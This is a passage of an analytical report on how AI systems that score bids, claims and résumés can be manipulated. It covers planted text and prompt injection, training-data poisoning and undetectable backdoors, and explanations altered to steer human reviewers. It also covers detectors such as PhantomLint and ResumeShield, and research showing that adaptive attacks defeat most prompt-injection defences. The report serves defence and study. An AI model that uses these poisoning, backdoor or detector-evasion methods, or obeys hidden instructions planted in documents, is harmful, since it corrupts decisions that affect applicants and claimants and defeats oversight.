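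McKinley and colleagues suggest that unstable scores can be a useful sign that people should look at a bid more closely. This seems sensible for honest bids, but a manipulated bid that scores highly every time would not be flagged.

### Bids written for two readers

Suppliers have always written bids to please evaluators. Belden, of the contract consultancy UpperEdge, argues that they now have every incentive to tailor bids to the buyer's language model as well. He cites a survey by Loopio in which 79% of proposal teams had used generative AI to prepare bids. That figure doesn't measure how many teams try to influence an AI evaluator.

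A model can favor an offer because it is described as a good deal, without checking whether it is one. Belden describes a 2025 experiment on product recommendations in which presenting a price as discounted, by about 26% on average, led models to recommend more products than actually halving the price did. He also asked a language model to review a contract for a client who wanted the right to leave a project early. The model praised the exit clauses, although their conditions made them extremely difficult to use. The contract example is one consultant's anecdote, and UpperEdge sells the expert review that he recommends, but anyone can repeat the test with a contract and a chatbot.

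Writing for a machine can be honest, as when a résumé describes real skills in an employer's words. National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) advises contractors to use precise terms and a clear structure so that AI summaries are less likely to distort their bids. But a bidder who advertises an exit right it has deliberately made unusable is trying to get a wrong decision, whether an AI or a person reads the bid.

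In harder cases, a supplier may fill a bid with phrases that models score highly, such as "proven methodology", without saying anything false. Each phrase is an ordinary boast, so an investigator could hardly show that the supplier meant to mislead anyone. If every bidder does this, the advantage may largely cancel out, as it did when many applicants praised themselves in their résumés. A smaller firm that can't afford a proposal team may then lose points for writing plainly.

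Suppliers can also influence the buyer before a tender opens. Large technology companies publish a lot about what they consider best practice. A buyer who asks a chatbot what to require from a supplier may get an answer based on that material and write it into the tender criteria. A supplier can't control what a chatbot retrieves, though. Belden doesn't claim that this has decided any contract.

### Criteria that fit one bidder

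An official who wants a particular company to win can do much more with the criteria than the company can do with its bid. Suppose bid A scores 90 for quality and 70 for price, while bid B scores 75 and 95. If quality has a weight of *w* and price has the rest, A wins when

$$90w+70(1-w)>75w+95(1-w),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad w>0.625.$$

If quality counts for 60% of the score, company B wins by 83 points to 82, but at 70% company A wins by 84 to 81. Either weight would look reasonable in a tender notice, so an official who knows roughly what each company will offer can choose the winner by choosing the weight. The official can also require a type of experience that only one company has.

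The AI system then scores each bid correctly against the published criteria, so an audit of the scoring would find no mistake. The wrong decision came earlier, when the official wrote criteria that broke the rules on fair competition. In this respect, the official is like an insurer that moves its threshold to avoid paying valid claims.

Corruption of this kind is much older than language models. The OECD describes a Hungarian study in which Katona and Fazekas (2024) searched 119,000 government tenders from 2011 to 2020 for subtle wording that favoured particular bidders. Adding the tender text to their model's data raised its accuracy from 77% to 82%. This suggests that the wording contains evidence of corruption, but the model still errs in nearly one case in five, so investigators can use it only to decide where to look.

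AI could make such criteria easier to write. Tempe, Arizona, has tried a tool that drafts scopes of work, evaluation criteria and questions for bidders, to save time and make documents more consistent. A dishonest official with a similar tool and copies of a favoured company's old bids could test dozens of versions of the criteria in an afternoon, then keep the most innocent-looking one that would still make that company win. No source reports that anyone has done this.

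AI may also help check the tenders themselves. ECM Connection's *Latvian Scientists Create A Tool For More Efficient Public Procurement Evaluation* (2026) reports that a Latvian government agency asked researchers whether AI could reduce the manual work of checking tenders, which includes looking for criteria that restrict competition. Two specialists often need several days to check one tender.

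### No confirmed case of a manipulated evaluator

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a bidder manipulating an AI system that evaluates bids. Belden, who has a commercial reason to warn buyers about bidders, says there is no evidence that the major companies that install business software hide prompts in their proposals.

The nearest cases are different because they concern bidders' own use of AI. A Polish company lost its place in a road tender after submitting an AI-generated bid that cited fake legal cases, according to Notes from Poland's *Firm excluded from Polish road tender after submitting AI-generated bid* (2025). The company says its price was the real reason, and nothing suggests it was trying to fool an AI evaluator. In Italy, a losing bidder argued that the winner's bid was unreliable because it relied on ChatGPT, but the winner had openly declared this, as Bird &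 Bird's *AI in tenders* explains.

The clearest attempt to plant instructions in official documents comes from a court case. OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026) describes a plaintiff who hid prompts in his filings to influence any AI system that read them. The court sanctioned him, although it doesn't use AI and the prompts could not have affected its decision.

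The lack of cases is only weak evidence that bidders behave well. Researchers were able to count hidden text in résumés only because a recruiting-software company gave them its files, and nobody seems to have published a similar count for bids. Buyers also don't always say whether AI will read a bid, and evaluators who don't look for hidden text are unlikely to find it.

Established bidders have much more to lose than job applicants. The risk of losing future work can deter them even when detection is unlikely, as with the repair shop that depends on one insurer. It does not deter a company that exists only to win one contract, because that company has no future work to lose.

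### Protests over undisclosed AI

Losing bidders have begun to complain about the government's use of AI. In the United States, they can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a watchdog that works for Congress, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

Trax International offered to run support services at the Army's White Sands Missile Range for about $420 million and lost to Southwest Range Services, which bid about $449 million. The Army rated both companies outstanding for mission capability, the most important factor, but found more strengths in Southwest Range's bid. After Trax protested, the Army conceded that it had recorded a weakness in Trax's bid by mistake. GAO denied the protest in May 2026 (*TRAX International Corporation*), finding that the mistake had not harmed Trax's chances because, even without it, Southwest Range had five significant strengths and Trax had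 one.

Trax sued in late July. Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026) reports that Trax alleges the mistaken weakness was an AI hallucination, with invented references to Trax's proposal, and that no evaluator had checked it. Trax also alleges that the Army's records don't show whether people or software identified Southwest Range's strengths. If so, some of those strengths could be errors too, and comparing the number of strengths may not settle whether AI errors affected the award. The Army declined to comment, and the court doesn't seem to have ruled yet.

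In January, GAO denied an earlier protest by Salient CRGT (*Salient CRGT, Inc*, 2026), which had lost an order for cloud services to a company with a lower price and better ratings. Salient had claimed that the agency used AI instead of its own evaluators, but GAO considered this claim abandoned, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026). Burr & Forman thinks Salient dropped the claim because it lacked supporting information.

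If these allegations are true, the failures would be ordinary errors or poor supervision. Neither company seems to have accused its rival of manipulating the software. A bidder who did suspect a rival would face the same difficulty, since a strange weakness in an evaluation could come from planted text, a hallucination or a tired official.

National Law Review advises contractors who lose a bid to check the explanation they receive for signs of undisclosed AI use, such as repetitive wording, factual mistakes and concepts that appear nowhere in the criteria. Factual mistakes are worth pursuing whether a person or an AI made them. Repetitive wording is weak evidence of AI use, because officials were already reusing stock criticisms, such as that a proposal lacked sufficient detail, long before they had chatbots.

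The AI's output would be better evidence, but the buyer may not have kept it. Special Operations Command told bidders that its tool doesn't save the reports it generates, so a losing bidder can't check them for hallucinations. It would also be harder for an investigator to tell whether planted text had affected the result, or whether an official had rerun the tool until the favoured company won. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* predicts that the first successful protest over AI will probably succeed because an agency failed to document its decision. A protester could win that argument without showing what the AI got wrong.

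## Tampering with the model or steering the human reviewer

A bidder who plants text in a tender to fool the evaluation system has to fool it again with the next bid. Someone who can alter the model could get every later case of a chosen kind approved, and someone who controls what the human reviewer reads may not need to fool the model at all. Most claimants, applicants and bidders lack the access needed for either, but suppliers, contractors and employees often have it.

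### A feature that marks claims as safe

In *The AI Threat to Fraud Detection That No One in Government Is Preparing For*, Linda Miller, who writes about fraud against US government programmes, gives the example of a state unemployment agency that plans to train a fraud detector on two years of claims. A criminal network learns of the plan and spends those two years submitting claims designed to corrupt the training. In the backdoor version, these claims share a harmless-looking combination of details, which the model learns to treat as a sign of honesty.

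Suppose the agency has records of 100,000 past claims, 10% of them marked as fraudulent. The fraud network has slipped in 200 claims with its chosen feature, all of which the agency marked as valid. The agency trains a model on 90,000 of the claims and holds back 10,000 for testing. The model may learn that claims with the feature are always safe. About 20 of the test claims have the feature, and because they are also marked as valid, approving them counts as correct. Accuracy looks normal until the network starts putting the feature on false claims.

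*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which mislabelling training images visibly reduced the accuracy of image classifiers. Backdoor poisoning worked on 97–100% of the images that carried the trigger and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most 3.3 percentage points.

Credit and fraud models mostly use tables of numbers and categories instead of images. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) planted backdoors in four types of model trained on such tables, and in most cases the backdoors worked nearly every time. Two standard defences never detected them, and two others failed in more than three-quarters of tests. However, the attackers in the main experiments had full access to the training data, which no claimant has.

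Some newer models use a set of past cases each time they make a decision. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports tests of two such models on network-security data. Planted cases produced the attacker's chosen answer at least 91.7% of the time when the trigger was present, while accuracy on ordinary cases stayed at 99.8% or higher. If an insurer used such a model, a planted case could affect decisions as soon as it entered the reference set, without retraining.

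### Who could reach the training data

A model's supplier has the most access to it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) imagine that the US tax authority buys a model to decide which tax returns need a human auditor. The supplier could build in a secret list of people whose returns always pass. It could also sell tax evaders a small change to their returns that makes the model approve them.

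A contractor who labels old claims as valid or fraudulent can mislabel some without touching the model. A claims handler can do the same by approving an accomplice's claims, because the insurer will use the handler's decisions as labels when it next trains its model.

*Defending via strategic ML selection* (Farchi, Shehory and Barash, 2019) describes an office that helps people apply for social security and charges a fee for each success. The office gains from any change that makes the model approve more people, so it has a motive to tamper with the agency's historical data. It may not need to break into any system to do this, because the applications it submits this year could later become training data.

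Claimants control what their past claims contain, but the agency decides how to label them. Only false claims that the agency approved and never identified as fraud train the model to approve similar ones. A model trained on past payments also learns from the frauds the agency missed, so an investigator who finds such cases in the training data can't assume that anyone meant to poison it.

Miller says most government agencies don't test for backdoors, but she gives no real example of one in a benefits system. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a poisoned claims or benefits model.

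### How much poison is enough

Lunghi and colleagues doubted that fraudsters could add enough transactions to influence a payment-fraud model. Their objection is strongest if the number of poisoned samples needed grows with the size of the training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that this number stays nearly constant for language models.

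Souly and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and gave the larger models more text. Adding 250 poisoned documents made models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but adding 100 did not. For the largest model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. They also fine-tuned existing models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

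In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tested an attack closer to making one class of cases go wrong. They added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones so that models would insert a chosen name, place, animal or year whenever they wrote a certain kind of text, such as a poem. The attack needed no trigger. It worked 39% of the time on average, and more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12 models in their most vulnerable set-up. The chosen words appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to unrelated tasks, and scores on standard tests changed by about one percentage point. Inserting a word into a poem is different from approving a payment, though, and a claims model that kept approving the same kind of false claim might be easier to notice.

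*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* cites studies in which 100–500 poisoned samples were enough to backdoor medical systems. In its main example, which is hypothetical, an insider adds 250 images to a collection of a million and causes a hospital network to miss cancers for years. In the fine-tuning attacks on medical models, exam scores hardly changed.

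More complicated behaviour can require much more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to work as agents that run commands on a computer, and tried to make them run a command of the attacker's choice. They used about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of poisoned text, roughly 240 times as much as in the 250 documents. Their largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of prompts with the more effective of two triggers, and for 10.5% of prompts with the other. Some attacks still worked with a two-hundredth of the poison. The backdoor survived the later training that turned the model into an agent, which used only clean data, and ordinary tests of ability didn't reveal it. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive that kind of training, but they found that further training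 on clean text slowly weakened one of them.

The figure of 250 therefore shows that a small share of the data can be enough, but it isn't a general threshold. A backdoor in a claims model might need fewer examples or many more, probably depending on the type of model and how unusual the feature is.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. If the company is dishonest, it can secretly sell customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in some cases the bank can't discover this by testing the model.

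Let *h* be a model from honest training and *h̃* a backdoored one. A test *T* examines a model and answers 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

$$\bigl|\Pr[T(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[T(h)=1]\bigr|\le \text{a negligible amount}.$$

The test flags both models almost equally often. "Efficient" means that the test's running time doesn't grow too fast as the model gets larger. A test with unlimited time might still find the backdoor.

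If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the company can add such a backdoor to any model, and the bank will have no feasible way to find even one application on which the original and backdoored versions disagree. This result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption that much of online security also relies on.

If the bank can also inspect the training data and everything inside the model, the proof covers only certain simple models, such as networks with a single hidden layer of random features. The proof assumes, as cryptographers generally believe, that particular mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve. In this version, the company runs the agreed training method on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses, so checking the data wouldn't help the bank.

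The theorem doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that anyone has sold a model with one. No one has proved that a backdoor can stay hidden under full inspection in large language models or in the decision-tree models that many companies use for tabular data. Planting such a backdoor also requires control over training, which a claimant lacks. The theorem concerns inspection of the model, not the loan application, so a bank can still catch the fraud by discovering that an applicant's income is invented, even if it never learns why the model approved the loan.

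### Recovering or removing a backdoor

A backdoor planted only by poisoning labels is easier to recover. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that the model had to learn from labelled examples which inputs trigger the backdoor. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker couldn't have taught it to the model that way either. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

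To reconstruct a backdoor, the defender needs full access to the model and a representative set of inputs that do and don't trigger it. An agency that has noticed three strange payments doesn't have that. Still, how a backdoor was planted matters when an organisation decides whom to trust. The organisation could in principle reconstruct one that a labelling contractor planted by changing labels alone, but perhaps not one that the model's supplier planted by tampering with the training.

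Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it, which they compare to washing one's hands without seeing the germs. The method works when the correct answers roughly follow certain simple mathematical rules. For example, a linear score satisfies

$$f(x)=f(x-r)+f(r)$$

for any *r*. Instead of asking the model about a suspicious claim *x*, an insurer could choose *r* at random, ask about *x − r* and *r*, and add the answers. If the backdoor affects 1% of such random queries, it spoils at most 2% of the pairs, and the insurer can repeat the process with other values of *r* and take the middle answer. (The real method chooses the queries more carefully, so that each one resembles an ordinary case.) Insurance policies are full of exclusions and yes-or-no conditions, so many claims decisions may not follow a simple enough rule. Goldwasser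 and colleagues call their evidence preliminary.

### Explanations that push people towards a decision

A manipulator who can't change a model's recommendation may be able to change the explanation shown with it. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, NeurIPS 2024) tested this in experiments. Participants saw a case, an AI recommendation, and a score for how much each detail or word had contributed to the recommendation. They then made the final decision.

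Li and Yin first recorded how 272 people responded to various explanations, with each person making 15 decisions. They trained a small neural network on these records to predict people's decisions. A program then searched for contribution scores that would make a chosen decision more likely while still appearing to support the AI's actual recommendation. The chosen decision depended on the group involved in each case. For example, the altered explanations pushed participants to predict that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants wouldn't.

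The table compares new participants who saw altered explanations with those who saw explanations from two standard methods, SHAP and LIME. A *p* value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the altered explanations had no effect.

| Decision | Saw altered explanations | Saw standard explanations | Effect on the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this person earn over $50,000? | 82 | 151 | More unequal false positives (*p* < 0.05) |
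| Will this defendant reoffend within two years? | 92 | 160 | More unequal false positives (*p* < 0.05) |
| Is this text biased? | 71 | 119 | More unequal false negatives (*p* < 0.01) |
| Is this text toxic? | 65 | 173 | More unequal false positives, weaker evidence (*p* < 0.1) |

A false positive here is a wrong "yes" and a false negative is a wrong "no". In each task, Li and Yin report an effect on only one of the two. The *p* values suggest that the effects are real in at least three tasks, but they don't show that they are large.

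Participants mostly rated the altered explanations as highly as the standard ones for usefulness, transparency and other qualities. The exception was the toxicity task, where people trusted the AI less with altered explanations than with LIME. These ratings indirectly measure whether anyone noticed the manipulation. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with. An experienced claims handler who sees hundreds of explanations might also be more suspicious than an online participant who spends about seven minutes on the study.

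The manipulator needs control over the explanations and access to records of how people responded to earlier ones. A company that supplies review software could easily have both. It could also use them to help people. When Li and Yin altered explanations to encourage correct decisions, accuracy improved in three of the four tasks.

### Good reasons for wrong answers

Many systems now explain their recommendations in ordinary prose. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed each of 205 people 40 exam-style questions, each question with an AI's answer and a written explanation. The answer was wrong for 30 of the 40 questions. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what it was based on.

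| Basis for trust | Average trust in wrong answers | Average trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| The person's own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

People relied on the explanation about 65% of the time, and when they did, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. People who relied on their own knowledge trusted right answers more than the others did, but trusted wrong answers about as much. This suggests that expertise may help reviewers accept good recommendations more than it helps them reject bad ones.

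The most persuasive explanations cited sources or statistics in a neutral tone. A falsified case summary, like those in the municipal experiments, could look much the same. But trust in wrong answers was about a point lower on easy questions than on hard ones, and an average near 4.5 is only slightly above the middle of the scale. The study measured trust rather than decisions, so it doesn't show how many people would have approved a payment.

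### When people follow the machine

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) review earlier research in *Position* and report that people tend to follow an AI's advice when they are short of time or when it has been accurate before. They are less likely to follow it when they are confident in their own judgement, and a few obvious errors can make them stop using it. The evidence on how risk and difficulty affect reliance is mixed. In some studies people relied on AI more when mistakes had serious consequences, while in others they preferred their own judgement for tasks such as surgery.

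Fan and colleagues conclude that an attack is "only halfway successful" if it fools only the model, because a person may still reject the result. They also found that just 9 of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples dealt meaningfully with human behaviour, so there is little direct evidence on how often people reject such results.

A manipulator who gets only twenty false claims through in ten thousand gives reviewers little reason to stop trusting the system. In the position paper's simulations, a few well-timed attacks could influence decisions more than frequent ones, because trust had time to build up between attacks. The simulations had no human participants.

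### What a signature adds

A reviewer can stop a manipulated claim by checking something the manipulator couldn't alter, for example by calling the shop that supposedly issued a receipt. This works whether the claimant forged a document or a supplier planted an undetectable backdoor, because the reviewer is checking the claim and not the model. But a reviewer who reads only the AI's summary and explanation has no independent information, so their approval adds little protection. If an insurer automatically pays claims with high scores, a backdoor that raises the score bypasses human review.

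Human sign-off can make detection less likely if the organisation relies on it too much. Suppose an insurer rechecks 16% of claims at random, and each check has an 80% chance of exposing a false one. The insurer catches about 13% of false claims, which is roughly the break-even rate for the $5,000 claim in the earlier example. It then has a person approve every payment and, feeling safer, cuts the random checks to 2%. If reviewers open the original documents for one claim in ten and catch 80% of the false claims they examine, the two measures together catch about 9.5%. The same false claim is now worth about $390 on average to the claimant. If reviewers opened the documents for half of all claims, the detection rate would be about 41%, and the claim would lose money on average.

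Reviewers therefore need time, access to the original evidence, and permission to disagree with the system. In Allianz's Project Nemo, the whole process takes less than five minutes, including the human decision. That may be reasonable for a $250 food claim, where a longer investigation could cost more than the claim, but such a quick review would be a weak safeguard for a large payment. Reviewers could also record their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, so that a persuasive explanation can't influence it.

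When a reviewer approves a false claim, the reviewer's signature makes the decision look more reliable than it is. Colleagues may assume somebody checked the facts, and a dishonest employee can blame the AI's recommendation. The insurer may also add the approved claim to its training data as a valid one, so misleading a reviewer can also poison the next model. Training only on claims whose facts someone has verified would reduce this risk but leave the insurer with far fewer examples.

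## Detecting a manipulated submission

Even with the original file and enough time, a reviewer needs to know what to look for. Some manipulations leave traces that software can find, such as text that doesn't appear on the page, while others consist only of a false statement in an otherwise normal file.

### The page and the text behind it

One of the most useful checks compares the text that software extracts from a document with the text a person can see. The two hireEZ detectors do this for résumés, and *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that does it for PDFs and web pages in general. The tool first searches each block of extracted text for wording that resembles any of ten suspicious phrases. If it finds a match, it draws that part of the page as an image, reads the image with text-recognition software, and lists the extracted words that are missing from the image. It can do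 this without identifying how the words were hidden. On 26 test documents, it found text hidden by all nine methods Murray tried, including a font whose letters are all blank.

The tool also found the hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that Murray collected, 65 of them CVs. But most of the documents came from Google searches for phrases much like those on the tool's own list, so both the search and the tool might have missed hidden instructions with unusual wording.

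Its false-alarm rate is more informative. On 3,257 papers from ICML, a machine-learning conference, the tool raised three alarms (0.09%), all false. Two came from non-English letters that the recognition software misread, and one from very small print. The organisers had reported hidden instructions in accepted papers, but the tool found none. The authors may have removed them before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

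The tool compares only blocks that resemble instructions, so it would probably miss a hidden list of skills, which is what applicants hide most often. The hireEZ detectors don't have this gap. Hidden instructions can also have an innocent purpose. Murray found one paper with a hidden request for AI reviewers to include a certain phrase, which would let the authors detect reviewers who had used a language model.

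### ResumeShield

Jay Barach's *ResumeShield*, released in September 2026, combines a detector with a procedure for cleaning a résumé before a language model reads it. The cleaning has four stages:

1. The software drops everything that a browser wouldn't display, such as hidden elements, comments and metadata.
2. It deletes invisible characters and replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets with Latin ones.
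3. It replaces phrases that match a list of known instructions with a visible marker.
4. It puts the remaining text inside a "fence" of two markers, and the employer's instructions tell the model to treat everything inside as data. The software first deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé, so an applicant can't close the fence early.

The first three stages filter text, so they depend on recognising suspicious text. The fourth, which Barach calls channel separation, is supposed to work whatever the text contains.

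The detector runs separately and gives each résumé a risk score. It sorts its findings from most to least serious, gives them weights *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and combines them:

$$r_1=w_1,\qquad r_i=r_{i-1}+\tfrac12\,w_i\,(1-r_{i-1}).$$

A final score of 0.30 makes a résumé "suspicious" and 0.70 makes it "malicious". Barach chose this scoring rule so that weak signals couldn't add up to a high score, but it only makes them add up more slowly. Seven findings with a weight of 0.3 each give a score of 0.74, so an honest applicant with a messy template could be labeled malicious.

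The benchmark contains 104 short, synthetic résumés, of which 32 are clean and 72 carry an instruction. Barach delivered the instructions in nine ways, eight concealed and one visible. Half of the instructions use well-known wording, and the other half are paraphrases that avoid the tool's phrase list. An attack succeeds if the screening model obeys the instruction, raises the score by more than 10 points out of 100, or moves the candidate up to the best verdict.

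The detector caught 68 of the 72 attacks and flagged none of the clean résumés. Barach then switched the cleaning stages on and off.

| Cleaning stages in use | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Replacing known instructions | 61.1% |
| Dropping text that isn't displayed | 33.3% |
| All three filters, without the fence | 16.7% |
| The fence alone | 0% |
| All four stages | 0% |

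The zeros follow from the benchmark's assumption that the screening model never follows instructions inside the fence. The model is a simple program that scores the fenced text on its merits and follows only the instructions it recognises outside the fence. Barach acknowledges this and expects a real language model to respect a fence only partly, but still concludes that separation beats filtering in general. But in the municipal experiments, which used real models, a simple filter stopped more attacks than marking where the applicant's text began and ended.

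The perfect record on clean résumés is also weak evidence, because a detector that wrongly flagged 9% of honest applicants would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 32. The first version can't read PDF or Word files either, and most applicants use those formats.

All four attacks that the detector missed were paraphrased instructions in visible text. Barach calls this a dilemma for the attacker, who can avoid the phrase list by paraphrasing but can avoid the concealment checks only by leaving the text where a recruiter may read it. The dilemma disappears when nobody reads the file, as with insurance claims that software pays automatically.

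Planted facts are the main gap. ResumeShield removes all hidden text, including a hidden list of false skills, but it does nothing about a false skill in visible text, which Barach excludes as a problem of truthfulness. The fence can't help either, because a false skill is just false data.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 files are manipulated, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It flags 90 manipulated files and 198 honest ones, so only 31% of its flags are correct. In general, if *π* is the share of manipulated files, *t* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of honest files it flags, the share of correct flags is

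$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{0.01\times0.90}{0.01\times0.90+0.99\times0.02}\approx0.31.$$

The same detector is much more or less reliable depending on how common manipulation is.

| Manipulated files in 10,000 | Manipulated files flagged | Honest files flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 83% |

An employer who automatically rejected every flagged applicant in the 1% case would turn away 198 honest people to stop 90 manipulators. An honest applicant whose decorative header triggers the detector once will probably be flagged by every employer that uses the same software, and may never learn why. Barach warns that these mistakes are unlikely to affect applicants equally, because unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates people have.

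For 90% of flags to be correct at the same catch rate, the detector could flag only about 0.1% of honest files. Murray's tool achieved that on academic papers, though résumés have more varied layouts. Zhang and colleagues found that only 0.9% of DataSentinel's flags were correct in a test where 1% of résumés contained hidden text, which is slightly worse than if it had flagged every résumé.

A human reviewer can remove many of the false alarms. If the reviewer confirms 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, the 288 flags shrink to about 95, of which 90% are correct, and the number of honest people rejected falls from 198 to about 10. At two minutes a file, the review takes less than ten hours. Review works well for hidden text because the software can show the reviewer the exact passage, whereas a reviewer who sees only a high risk score has nothing to check.

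### Attackers who test the detector

The 90% catch rate may not last once manipulators know about the detector. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model produce forbidden content). Most of these defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers used programs that improved each attack based on the response to the previous one, and also held a contest with more than 500 people. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

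Four of the 12 defenses were separate detectors. The automated attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, and combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, much as ResumeShield's fence does. It had let through about 1% of fixed attacks, but it let through more than 95% of attacks that adapted to it.

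These attackers saw the detector's confidence score after each attempt and had a large computing budget, while a job applicant typically sends one file and gets a rejection with no explanation. Their goals were also different, such as making an AI agent take an unauthorised action, so the percentages don't measure how often someone could raise a résumé's score. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attempts, and most hidden text in real résumés seems to be unsophisticated. The greater danger is probably a seller of résumé services who can buy the same screening software and test it privately.

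Other tests have given similar results. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker made more than 20,000 attempts against nine set-ups, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary code that checked the model's answers before releasing them let nothing through in 15,000 attacks.

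That last test was about keeping secrets, which code can recognise exactly, but code can't recognise that a score of 82 is undeserved. The nearest equivalent for an AI-supported decision is a program that compares the figures in the model's summary with those in an official record. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues more generally that lasting defences tend to use things an attacker can't easily change, such as a text's origin or whether different models disagree about it.

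### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Altered images have proved similarly hard to detect. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detection methods and found that many failed even when the attacker didn't know about them. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) later proved the result in its title, which helps explain why claims of easy detection deserve suspicion.

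Call a detector robust at distance *ε* if it classifies the original input correctly and, for every altered version within *ε*, either rejects it or classifies it correctly. Tramèr proves that anyone who has such a detector can build a classifier that gives the right answer for every alteration within *ε*/2, without the option of rejecting anything. The classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the input it receives, and if the detector accepts the input, it uses the detector's answer.
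2. If the detector rejects the input, it searches everything within *ε*/2 of that input for a version the detector accepts, and uses the answer for that one.

The search always finds something, because the detector accepts the unaltered original, which is within *ε*/2. Anything else it finds is at most *ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε* from the original, and the detector gives no wrong answers within that distance. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at *ε*/2 yields a detector robust at *ε*.

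The same steps work for an adversary who wants one specific wrong decision. If a detector never accepts as valid an invalid claim altered by up to *ε*, the new classifier never labels as valid an invalid claim altered by up to *ε*/2. So anyone who says they can detect such manipulation also implies that they could build a model that resists it over half the distance.

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One implied a classifier that would get 75% of altered CIFAR-10 photographs right at a distance where the best known classifier got 30%. The main reason was that most developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

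The theorem doesn't rule out good detectors. The search in the second step could take impractically long, so a fast detector might exist without a fast classifier. For generative tasks, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that, under cryptographic assumptions, a defence that computes more after seeing the input can be stronger than any fixed model.

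The theorem also requires a distance measure in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The usual measure for patches stuck on an image does not meet this requirement. For paperwork, the bigger problem is the assumption that a small change leaves the right answer the same, since changing one digit in an income can make an applicant eligible. Hidden text is easier to detect than the theorem might suggest, because software can compare the text in the file with the text visible on the page.

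### Edited photographs

An insurer that receives a photograph usually has no other version to compare it with. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on 638 real photographs and 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated publicly. One of the edited images was used much like a false insurance claim. According to a Chinese newspaper, somebody removed two parked vehicles from the picture and submitted it as proof of having cleared a fire hazard.

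Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of the share of AI images caught and the share of real photographs accepted, so guessing would score 50%.

| Detectors | AI images caught | Real photographs flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten visual detectors, average | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Six specialist language models, average | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| Eight general language models, average | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
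| Best single model, Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

If 1% of an insurer's photographs were fake and the best model performed as it did here, about 28% of the photographs it flagged would be fake, and it would miss four in ten fakes.

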